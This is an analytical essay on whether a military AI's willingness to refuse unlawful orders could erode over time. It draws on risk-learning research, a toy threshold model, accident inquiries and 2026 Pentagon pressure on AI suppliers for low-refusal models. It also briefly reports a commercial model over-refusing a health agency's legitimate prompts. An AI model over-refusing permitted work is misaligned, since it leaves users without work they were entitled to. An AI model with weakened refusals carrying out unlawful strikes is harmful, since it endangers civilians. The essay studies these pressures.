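In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. In one follow-up study, according to the supplementary material, everyone saw data on the risk of failure, but only one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option. They could feel safer than the others despite knowing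 the same statistical risk.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the finding to hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. They also found that people took more risks after a near-miss they saw as a disaster that hadn't happened, but more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that had almost happened. Two of the three researchers had run the original experiments, so this is not an independent replication. The studies also tested individual decisions in invented situations, whereas premise 5 concerns organisations making many decisions over years.

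For a military AI, a near-miss might be an unlawful strike on a house whose family happened to be away. The result alone would give no cause for alarm, so an investigator would have to look at why the system carried out the order. An unlawful strike that does kill people can also look like a success to the procurer, if the procurer is lucky and nobody establishes that it was unlawful.

A procurer can reasonably take some reassurance from a month in which no wrongful compliance comes to light. Suppose it thinks a new setting is equally likely to cause four or eight wrongful compliances a month, and that inquiries establish one in ten. The chance of such a month is about 66% if the true number is four and 43% if it is eight. After one such month, the procurer should raise its estimate of the chance that the number is four from 50% to about 60%. This is far too little evidence to confirm that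 the new setting is safe.

### Why a bad outcome can make an organisation too cautious

Learning from experience can also push in the other direction. People repeat actions that turned out well and avoid those that turned out badly. If an action turned out badly only through bad luck, they never find out, because they have stopped trying it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

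Denrell describes the asymmetry more exactly in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Someone who overrates an option will keep choosing it and discover the mistake, but someone who underrates it will avoid it and stay wrong. Merely choosing the option less often is enough to produce the bias, because the person then gets less of the evidence that would correct the error.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be for an AI that can refuse orders. Suppose a force gives ten kinds of order, each 1,000 times over ten years, and 1% of each kind are unlawful. Inquiries confirm one in ten of the unlawful orders, and after the first confirmed case of any kind, the procurer permanently sets the system to refuse that kind. Each order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being confirmed as unlawful. After ten years, the system would on average refuse about six of the ten kinds,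 although they were no more likely to be unlawful than the kinds it still carried out.

This is a real objection to premise 5 for any organisation that reacts strongly to established errors and then leaves the new restriction unchanged. It is weaker for armed forces, for the same two reasons as the apple-tasting argument: commanders complain about refusals, and inquiries miss many unlawful strikes.

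The hot stove effect can apply to refusals as well. If a system refuses an order and its developer gets an angry call from a general, the developer may train it not to refuse orders of that kind. The developer would then learn how useful those refusals were only if an inquiry examined the strikes that followed. Which way the threshold for refusing moves therefore depends on whether refusing or complying more often leads to something unpleasant for the people who set it, and on how much they adjust it after each unpleasant event.

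### A threshold that responds to complaints

The earlier example of 1,000 orders a month shows how these pressures combine. The system refuses 65 orders, 49 of them lawful, and carries out four unlawful ones. Inquiries confirm one in ten of these wrongful compliances. Suppose each refusal produces a complaint that raises the threshold by 0.01 percentage points, while each confirmed wrongful compliance lowers it by one percentage point. One confirmed case then offsets 100 complaints.

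If *N* is the number of refusals a month, *W* the number of wrongful compliances and *d* the share of those that inquiries establish, the threshold changes each month by

0.01*N* − *dW* percentage points.

At first this is 0.65 − 0.40, a rise of 0.25 points a month. The movement stops when *N* = 100*dW*, that is, when there are 100 complaints for every established wrongful compliance.

To see where that happens, suppose the threshold starts at 30% and that at 40%, as in the earlier example, the system would refuse 36 orders a month and carry out eight unlawful ones. Suppose also that both numbers change linearly between the two thresholds.

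| | Threshold | Refusals a month | Wrongful compliances a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 30.0% | 65 | 4.0 |
| **After one year** | 32.1% | 59 | 4.8 |
| **After two years** | 33.0% | 56 | 5.2 |
| **After three years** | 33.3% | 55 | 5.3 |
| **Where it settles** | 33.6% | 54 | 5.4 |

The threshold changes by at most a quarter of a point on average in any month, yet wrongful compliance ends up 36% higher. As the threshold rises, refusals and complaints become rarer and established errors more common, until the upward and downward pressures on it balance. On these assumptions, the system's refusals decline for a few years and then roughly level off.

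Better detection can reverse the drift. If inquiries establish one wrongful compliance in five instead of one in ten, the threshold at first falls by 0.15 points a month (0.65 − 0.80). If the same linear relationships hold below 30%, it settles at about 28.6%. The threshold falls whenever the detection rate is above about 16%. In this example, a force that established 24% of its unlawful strikes, the coalition's rate for civilian-harm incidents in Iraq and Syria, would become more cautious, but the real rate for unlawful strikes may well be lower.

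Slow inquiries also let the threshold rise. If the system is new and no inquiry finishes until a year after the strike, only complaints affect the threshold during the first year. It would climb to about 37% before the first findings began to lower it, and by then the system would be carrying out almost seven unlawful orders a month.

All these figures are invented, and much of the result depends on the weights. If each complaint raised the threshold by 0.02 points, the threshold would rise even when inquiries established one case in five. The model also treats every established case alike, although one strike like the one at Minab could lower the threshold by far more than a point. It leaves out improvements in the system's accuracy and changes in the orders that commanders give. Real cases also come in whole numbers, so the threshold would move unevenly. In about two months out of three,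 no wrongful compliance would come to light and the threshold would rise by 0.65 points. One established case would then cancel more than a month of such rises.

Most importantly for premise 5, the model produces small steps without any normalization. A complaint or an established error has the same effect in the third year as in the first. Suppose instead that officials come to regard an occasional unlawful strike as a normal consequence of using the system, and each established case lowers the threshold by only half a point. The threshold would then settle at about 39%, with 7.7 wrongful compliances a month. In this example, normalization increases wrongful compliance far more than complaints alone did.

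### How to recognise normalization of deviance

Calling a change in the refusal threshold normalization of deviance requires evidence of four things:

1. **An original standard.** Someone set a limit on what the system should carry out, and it is still possible to find out what that limit was.
2. **Repeated departures without consequence.** The system went beyond the limit several times, and nothing happened that made the organisation stop.
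3. **A revised sense of what is normal.** People began to judge new departures by recent practice instead of the original limit.
4. **No decision on the total change.** People approved or tolerated individual steps, but nobody with the authority to do so considered the whole distance and accepted it.

The shuttle case clearly has an original standard, repeated departures from it and a revised sense of what is normal, but it is more debatable whether anyone decided on the total change. In August 1985 Thiokol and NASA's booster managers presented the entire history of burned rings to headquarters. They recommended faster work on a solution but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Presidential Commission found the history detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. After the briefing, headquarters could hardly claim that nobody had shown it the total. But the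 briefing covered whether the present design was safe to fly, not whether NASA would have accepted burned rings at the start. The case fits Vaughan's concept best up to that summer.

For a military AI, an original standard may be the hardest of the four to find. NASA began by expecting that gas would not reach the rings, but developers typically don't set a language model's threshold for refusing as a number. If nobody recorded how often the first version refused particular kinds of order, people could later disagree about whether the threshold had changed.

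A change counts as normalization of deviance only if nobody decided on the total change, so an openly ordered change doesn't qualify. That rules out the direct effects of the Pentagon's 2026 policy changes on AI suppliers, which it announced openly. But a ministry that tells suppliers to make their systems refuse less, without specifying how much less, has decided only on the direction. If a developer then loosens its system ten times, and the buyer compares each version only with the previous one, the result can be normalization of deviance even though it began with an order.

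## What happened to weapon controls and safety alarms after errors

No armed force has published figures on how its AI systems' refusals have changed over time, so nobody can yet check premise 5 directly. But people have spent decades adjusting other controls that can stop an action, such as locks on missiles, rules on when a ship may fire, altitude alarms and automatic brakes. Such a control can block something that should have gone ahead (a false stop, like a wrongful refusal) or let through something it should have blocked (a missed stop, like wrongful compliance). Official inquiries into several of these controls record which error people noticed, whom they blamed and what they changed.

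### Nuclear weapons

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding. Eric Schlosser describes the accident in *Command and Control* (2013), his history of mishaps with American nuclear weapons. Much of the book is about engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, who spent years pressing the armed forces to fit better safety devices.

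Their design paired a "strong link" with a "weak link". The strong link keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a pattern of pulses that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The weak link fails early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the heat can defeat the strong link. In November 1974 Sandia formally warned the government about older weapons on bombers kept ready for take-off, and urged it to refit or retire them. In Schlosser's account, the Air Force gave the work lower priority than buying new weapons, and worried that extra devices would make the bombs less reliable. A short-range missile that had troubled the engineers stayed on alert bombers until 1990.

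No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, so there was no failure to prevent one to investigate and nobody to blame. Each accident that ended without a nuclear explosion could pass for evidence that the existing safety devices worked. A safety device that made a weapon fail in war was just as hypothetical, but the armed forces had studied the circumstances in detail. In a review of Schlosser's book, Bruce Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, says that Schlosser obtained top-secret studies. All of them concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Anyone who took those studies seriously had a reason to distrust a device that might delay a launch.

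In the 1960s, Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, believed that technical locks protected the Minuteman missiles, a force that grew to 1,000. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed the locks but set them all to zeros, because it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with an authorised one. When Blair told McNamara this, he asked, "Who the hell authorized that?"

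The Air Force denies ever using a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military gave this answer to a congressional committee. Citing a 1973 technical manual, Blair (2015) replied that until 1977 crews had to set a panel in their launch centre to eight zeros before the missiles would accept a launch command, and that every crew knew the number.

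Part of the dispute may be over the word "code", since the Air Force might not use it for a setting that everyone knew. Blair's claim is more specific, but the dispute remains unresolved. If he is right about the panel, the lock would not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch, although other safeguards remained, such as the rule that two officers had to turn their keys together.

Blair's account would not fit the argument about drift well. A military command disabled a control in one step because it thought a false stop was possible, though nobody had complained about a real refusal. The defence secretary apparently never learned of the decision and continued to believe that the lock he had bought worked.

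### The *Stark* and the *Vincennes*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet flew down the Persian Gulf towards the US frigate *Stark*. Iraq was at war with Iran and regularly attacked ships in the Gulf, but it was practically an American ally and had never attacked a US warship. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships.

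The US Navy (2018) has released a heavily redacted copy of its inquiry, which traces the attack almost minute by minute. At about 9.03 pm, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked to radio the standard warning, and the officer in charge of the ship's defences answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed. The jet fired one missile at about 9.07 and another a minute later. The *Stark* sent its first warning at 9.08 but did not fire, and both missiles hit at about 9.09, killing 37 sailors.

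The crew had expected the jet to fly past, as the others had, and were preparing to write a routine report about it. The ship's last line of defence was the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can engage incoming missiles by itself. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that the captain said he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. It was on standby during the attack, so the precaution against mistaken shots had made the ship more likely to miss an incoming missile.

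The rules in force that night already allowed the *Stark* to fire first. They stated that US forces did "not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack". The Navy's investigator judged the rules sufficient, but the Pentagon revised them anyway. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the change a year later in an endorsement to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The new rules clarified when commanders could act against hostile intent and stressed that they didn't have to wait to be shot at. A September 1987 notice warned pilots in the region that US ships were taking additional precautions.

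Yet the cruiser *Vincennes*'s orders in 1988 also included the sentence about not absorbing a first attack, taken from the same standing order as before. The revision seems to have changed what the Navy expected of captains more than what it allowed them to do, a distinction the Naval Institute article draws in discussing the *Stark*.

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew briefly picked up a signal they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, and labelled the airliner an F-14. The captain, Will Rogers, had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited. As the aircraft approached, a sailor reported several times that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's data showed it climbing, but the officer advising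 Rogers passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. The *Vincennes* shot the airliner down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

Two of the senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, and added that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", which Rogers would have had to treat the same way. Accurate information might have saved the airliner under the same rules if Crist was right, but if Crowe was right, better information about its height and type would probably not have helped, and the rules were more to blame.

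The *Stark* attack therefore changed the rules that governed the *Vincennes*, but nobody has established that the airliner would have survived under the old rules. Much else had changed by then. US and Iranian forces had fought a battle in April 1988, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas in June, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The regional command also gave its ships little help in recognising airliners. It first sent them a timetable of commercial flights on 28 June, and Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late.

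A less serious error in June had shown the danger. The frigate *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai, and when the pilot turned as instructed, he came close to another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested formally, and the US embassy apologised.

The two captains fared very differently. Glenn Brindel of the *Stark* and his weapons officer left the Navy with severe reprimands, and Brindel had to retire at a lower rank (Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won’t Be Court-Martialed*). He protested that the investigation had not gone "high enough" (Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn’t Go ‘High Enough’*) and that the ship's radars and electronics had not worked as advertised (Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*). The Navy's inquiry had concluded the opposite. Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard the *Vincennes* and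 held Iran principally responsible for the disaster. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed that Rogers had done "what his nation expected of him" (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*). In 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his time in command of the ship.

This contrast doesn't prove that the Navy punishes holding fire more than a mistaken shot, because Brindel was in his cabin shortly before the missiles hit and two weapons posts were empty, whereas Rogers was at his post and acted on what his crew told him. Even so, other captains could easily have concluded that holding fire would hurt their careers more. Brindel's punishment also goes against premise 2, under which blame for a failure to act falls on the machine. He tried to blame the machine, but the blame fell on him. He might have had more success if an automatic system had refused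 his order to fire.

The death tolls can go into the threshold formula, *R*/(*R* + *C*). If wrongly holding fire leads to 37 deaths (*R*) and wrongly firing leads to 290 (*C*), a captain should hold fire whenever the chance that the aircraft is harmless exceeds 37/327, or about 11%. If the Navy gives a foreign passenger's death a tenth of the weight of a sailor's, *C* falls to 29 and the threshold rises to 56%. This calculation is crude, because a missile can sink a ship with everyone aboard, which would make *R* much larger. But a navy could come to accept far more risk to airliners by counting only the deaths it has to answer for.

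After the shootdown, Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled every aircraft leaving Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe recommended changes to the ship's displays, which did not show the captain directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Better displays could reduce both kinds of error, whereas correcting the label affected how much evidence it took to treat an aircraft as hostile.

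### Mistaken shots that led to restraint

A mistaken shot can make a force more cautious when it kills the force's own people or allies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Patriot had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles, and its crews had only moments to decide whether to trust that classification.

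The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. In this case, official findings concentrated on the identification equipment, the software and the crews' training, placing much of the blame for a harmful shot on the machine and its procedures.

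The Pentagon's response differed across these three air-defence cases. It encouraged captains to fire earlier after the *Stark* held fire and American sailors died. After Patriot batteries killed American and British airmen, its advisers recommended more human control over firing. The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and the Pentagon cleared the crew and made narrower corrections. Three cases can't establish a rule, but this pattern is what we would expect from premise 4 if officials respond most to deaths on their own side.

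Afghanistan doesn't fit that pattern. In May 2009 US aircraft bombed the village of Granai, and the Afghan government said 140 civilians died. In July General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, told his officers in a tactical directive to limit air strikes on homes. He argued that a force could win battles and still lose the war by turning the population against it. President Hamid Karzai had also complained publicly about civilian deaths. The victims were foreign, but the American strategy depended on Afghan support, and the Afghan government could embarrass Washington.

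According to the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, Afghan government and international forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. The directive may have contributed to the fall, but it took effect halfway through 2009, and other things changed in those years.

False stops soon had visible victims too. In September 2009 officers repeatedly refused artillery support to US trainers and Afghan soldiers who had walked into an ambush at Ganjgal. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds. Some soldiers and reporters blamed McChrystal's directive, but an official investigation blamed negligent leadership at the unit's headquarters, and the Army reprimanded two officers. In August 2010 McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, reissued the directive. He kept its emphasis on protecting civilians but barred subordinates from adding restrictions without his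 approval. Some of them had apparently been applying a stricter rule than McChrystal's.

A larger relaxation came in 2017, when Defence Secretary James Mattis made many more air strikes possible by dropping a requirement that enemy fighters be close to US or Afghan forces before aircraft could strike them. Neta Crawford, a political scientist with the Costs of War project, estimated that international air strikes killed about 330% more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. According to US Air Force figures, aircraft also released more than five times as many weapons, so the extra deaths aren't evidence that the average strike had become less careful.

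Each of these changes to the Afghan rules was an order from someone with the authority to give it. Restraint lasted while senior officers thought civilian deaths were losing them the war, and it weakened as American strategy changed and troops complained. These changes were not drift, but buyers of a military AI could come under the same pressures.

### Alarms and brakes that got in the way

Civil cases are useful because accident investigators publish more than armed forces do. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 crashed while approaching the airport in Guam, a US territory. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-300* reports that 228 of the 254 people on board died.

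Controllers at Guam had a system that compared an aircraft's height with the ground below it and sounded an alarm if the aircraft was too low. It had produced numerous false alarms. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), from the files of the National Transportation Safety Board, sets out how the FAA dealt with them:

1. In March 1993 staff at Guam prepared software settings that confined the alarm to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles away. The facility, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre had reportedly agreed on this as a temporary measure. Nobody documented the agreement.
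2. The change took effect in February 1995.
3. In July 1995 an evaluation of the facility noted that the alarm was running but inhibited. It mentioned a notice to pilots that nobody could later find.
4. In February 1996 staff prepared a new version of the software and carried the same settings over. It went into use that April.

The ring covered less than 4% of a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles, and none of the airspace where aircraft descended to land. NTSB's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) concluded that a working alarm would have given controllers enough time to warn the crew, and the crew enough time to avoid the crash. It also found that the FAA's quality assurance for the system was inadequate.

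The crew still took most of the blame. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and carry out the approach properly and his colleagues' failure to monitor him. It lists the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the alarm as a contributing factor. The FAA's summary leaves out "intentional" and says the inhibition was "due to reliability concerns".

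Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the alarm with settings adjusted to reduce false alarms, but controllers still got an average of 18 a day, or more than 6,500 a year. People at Guam had therefore put up with thousands of interruptions a year to guard against an accident that might never happen. Their irritation was reasonable, and technical changes could relieve some of it without silencing the alarm.

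The Guam case meets some of the conditions for normalization of deviance. The system departed from its original standard for more than two years without consequence, and by 1996 staff were copying the inhibited settings as if they were normal. But officials silenced the alarm almost completely in one step, rather than gradually. They meant to reverse the change, then gradually forgot to. A developer could do the same to a military AI by relaxing its refusals for one urgent operation and then training the next version from the relaxed one.

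Uber's engineers had a similar problem with a self-driving test car. A car that brakes hard for every possible hazard gives a jerky ride and can be hit from behind. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reports that Uber switched off emergency braking while the computer was driving to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, a feature called "action suppression" held back extreme manoeuvres. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking because Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

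On 18 March 2018 the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As the car approached, its software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost track of where she was heading. KQED reports that 1.3 seconds before impact the system determined that the car needed to brake hard, but by design it did not brake. The human operator, whose job was to step in, had been watching a television show on her phone.

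The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the behaviour of both the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" at Uber, according to FenderBender's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019). A prosecutor found no basis for charging the company in 2019, and only the operator was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits her well, although she had neglected a duty she could have performed.

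The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's changes after the Tempe crash, which included letting its software brake hard in an emergency and leaving Volvo's system switched on. At both Guam and Tempe, people suppressed a control because of its false stops, then restored it after publicly visible deaths. Unlike the usual procurer, Uber both developed the system and ran the cars. The engineers who set the braking threshold had to deal with the false stops themselves, but the missed stop killed someone outside the company.

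### Comparing the cases

| Control | Error that people saw | Who took the blame | How the control changed | Ordered or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear safety devices** | Accidents that stopped short of a nuclear explosion | Nobody, for an explosion that never happened | Improvements came many years after Sandia's warning | A slow response, with no single decision to leave the risk in place |
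| **Minuteman locks** (disputed) | None | Nobody | Set to zeros, on Blair's account | Ordered inside the Air Force, without the defence secretary's knowledge |
| **Firing rules after the *Stark*** | Holding fire, 37 deaths | Captain and weapons officer | Captains under more pressure to fire early | Ordered |
| **Firing rules after the *Vincennes*** | A mistaken shot, 290 deaths | Mainly Iran, in the Pentagon's view | Correction to a default label, advice on displays | Ordered |
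| **Patriot** | Mistaken shots, 3 deaths | Largely the system and its procedures | Advice to give operators more control | Recommended by an official panel |
| **Air strikes in Afghanistan** | Civilian deaths, later refused fire support | US forces, later two officers | Tightened in 2009, loosened in stages | Ordered each time |
| **Altitude alarm at Guam** | False alarms, then a crash with 228 deaths | Crew first, FAA second | Silenced, then restored | Ordered as temporary, then left in place |
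| **Uber's emergency braking** | Erratic driving, then one death | Operator first, Uber second | Suppressed, then restored | Chosen by engineers |

Several cases support premise 3, because the people in charge of a control adjusted it to reduce whichever error was troubling them. The cases support premise 4 less consistently. People weakened the controls at Guam and Uber because they feared false stops, and did the same to the Minuteman locks if Blair is right, but they strengthened controls after fatal missed stops at Granai, Guam and Tempe.

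The cases give hardly any support to the idea in premise 5 that a control loosens through many small steps. Most of the changes were large and deliberate. Guam comes closest, because a temporary setting became permanent without a further decision, but the space shuttle is still a better example of a standard that shifted gradually. These cases suggest that if a refusal threshold rises, it may do so through a few large changes, some of which senior leaders never hear about.

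### What accident reports leave out

Most of these cases are known only because a disaster followed. Suppose 100 organisations loosen an alarm and 100 tighten one, and fatal accidents follow at five in the first group and one in the second. Someone reading only the accident reports would find five loosened alarms for every tightened one, even though the two changes were equally common. They would also miss every case in which loosening a control was sensible and nothing went wrong.

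The FAA's response to the Guam accident was unusual because it also checked other sites. It rechecked the altitude alarm at all 193 sites that had one and found that nobody at Fayetteville, North Carolina, had adapted the settings to a new radar. It also sent aircraft to test the alarm at 23 sites and found an area at Florence, South Carolina, where the alarm was inhibited and nobody had noticed. Aspen and Palm Springs had many alarms, and the FAA was helping both reduce the number.

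Most sites seem to have kept their control working, which suggests that people don't inevitably silence one that annoys them. But test flights at only 23 sites found one hidden fault, so the 170 sites where the FAA did not run test flights may have had others. For a military AI, the equivalent would be testing every system in service after finding one whose threshold had changed.

None of these controls judged whether an order was lawful. A missile lock checks a code, an altitude alarm compares numbers and a car's software scans for obstacles. In the naval and Afghan cases, people made the judgement. None of the machines refused an instruction because carrying it out would be wrong, so the cases can't show how commanders would react to a machine that did.

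The controllers at Guam also knew more about their false alarms than a commander would usually know about a refusal. When an alarm sounded and the aircraft landed safely, they had some evidence that the alarm hadn't been needed. After the crash, investigators could compare the aircraft's path with the ground and establish what a working alarm would have done. A refused strike leaves no such evidence, so complaints about a military AI would be less reliable than those at Guam.

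## What military buyers have asked of AI suppliers in 2025 and 2026

Unlike a missile lock or an altitude alarm, the AI models that US defence agencies have used since 2024 can at least try to judge whether an order is lawful. In 2026, American officials put in writing how much resistance they would accept from these models and the companies that make them. Some of their demands concern what a contract allows, and others concern how the model behaves. Only the latter would directly change the refusal threshold.

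### "Any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed that year to build military prototypes of their models.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon. He told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a product. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He didn't mention models that refuse orders, but an official who objected to a refusal might well call it ideological.

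Other parts of the strategy could affect refusals indirectly. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Anyone who denies a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the denial to an under secretary within seven days. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend.

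He also ordered measures of how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and these measures will be the main basis for decisions to fund or drop a system. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders a month, a higher threshold cut refusals from 65 to 36. Completed orders would rise by 29, from 935 to 964, which would count as an improvement on a measure of use. Four of those 29 orders are unlawful, but they would also count in the system's favour unless the Pentagon included civilian harm in its measure of mission impact.

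### The dispute with Anthropic

The fullest public account of what happened next is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin relied largely on undisputed facts.

Anthropic limited its commercial model by training Claude to follow human values and intentions, running software that could detect and sometimes block harmful use, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, had a monitor that could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the monitor's results. The usage policy for the military was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical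 means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law.

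Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a company from sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the supply-chain designation would treat it as a danger.

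Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, accusing the company of "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk". About an hour later Hegseth said Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract with the message "I think we are very close here."

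Apart from the argument over usage restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance, and the dispute didn't start with Claude refusing commanders' orders. The refusals that government lawyers kept citing happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

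The CDC case is a small, real example of premise 3, in which a customer complains about refusals and the developer reduces them. It doesn't show whether the model became worse at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic may have given disease researchers a version better suited to their work.

### Contract wording about refusals

The Pentagon was meanwhile negotiating with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document listed "Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defined them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to this version of the contract.

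OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew that statement within hours. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

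The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. It is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral party. OpenAI signed the final contract on the day Trump banned Anthropic. That contract has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text, so outsiders can't check what, if anything, replaced the phrase.

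Even if OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon asked a supplier for a model that rarely refuses. This is the most direct public evidence that a military buyer wanted a higher refusal threshold. The Pentagon set no number and, as far as the released text shows, did not distinguish between lawful and unlawful requests, so a model that never refused anything would meet its terms.

A draft clause for federal contracts from March 2026, which bound no supplier, was more selective. It barred systems from refusing requests because of their suppliers' discretionary policies. Refusing to break the law of war is arguably not discretionary, so the clause could still allow rightful refusals. But a trained model usually has no separate record of which refusals come from law and which from company policy, and the government and the supplier could easily disagree about a particular case. The draft also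 made an exception for retraining. This could matter a great deal because a supplier can quickly switch off a filter or rewrite the system's instructions, but may be able to remove a learned refusal only by retraining the model.

### The June presidential memorandum

Trump made parts of the Pentagon's position government-wide policy on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires national security agencies to make sure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

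As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year. An agency head who grants one must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days, but Trump required no such report when an agency ends a contract.

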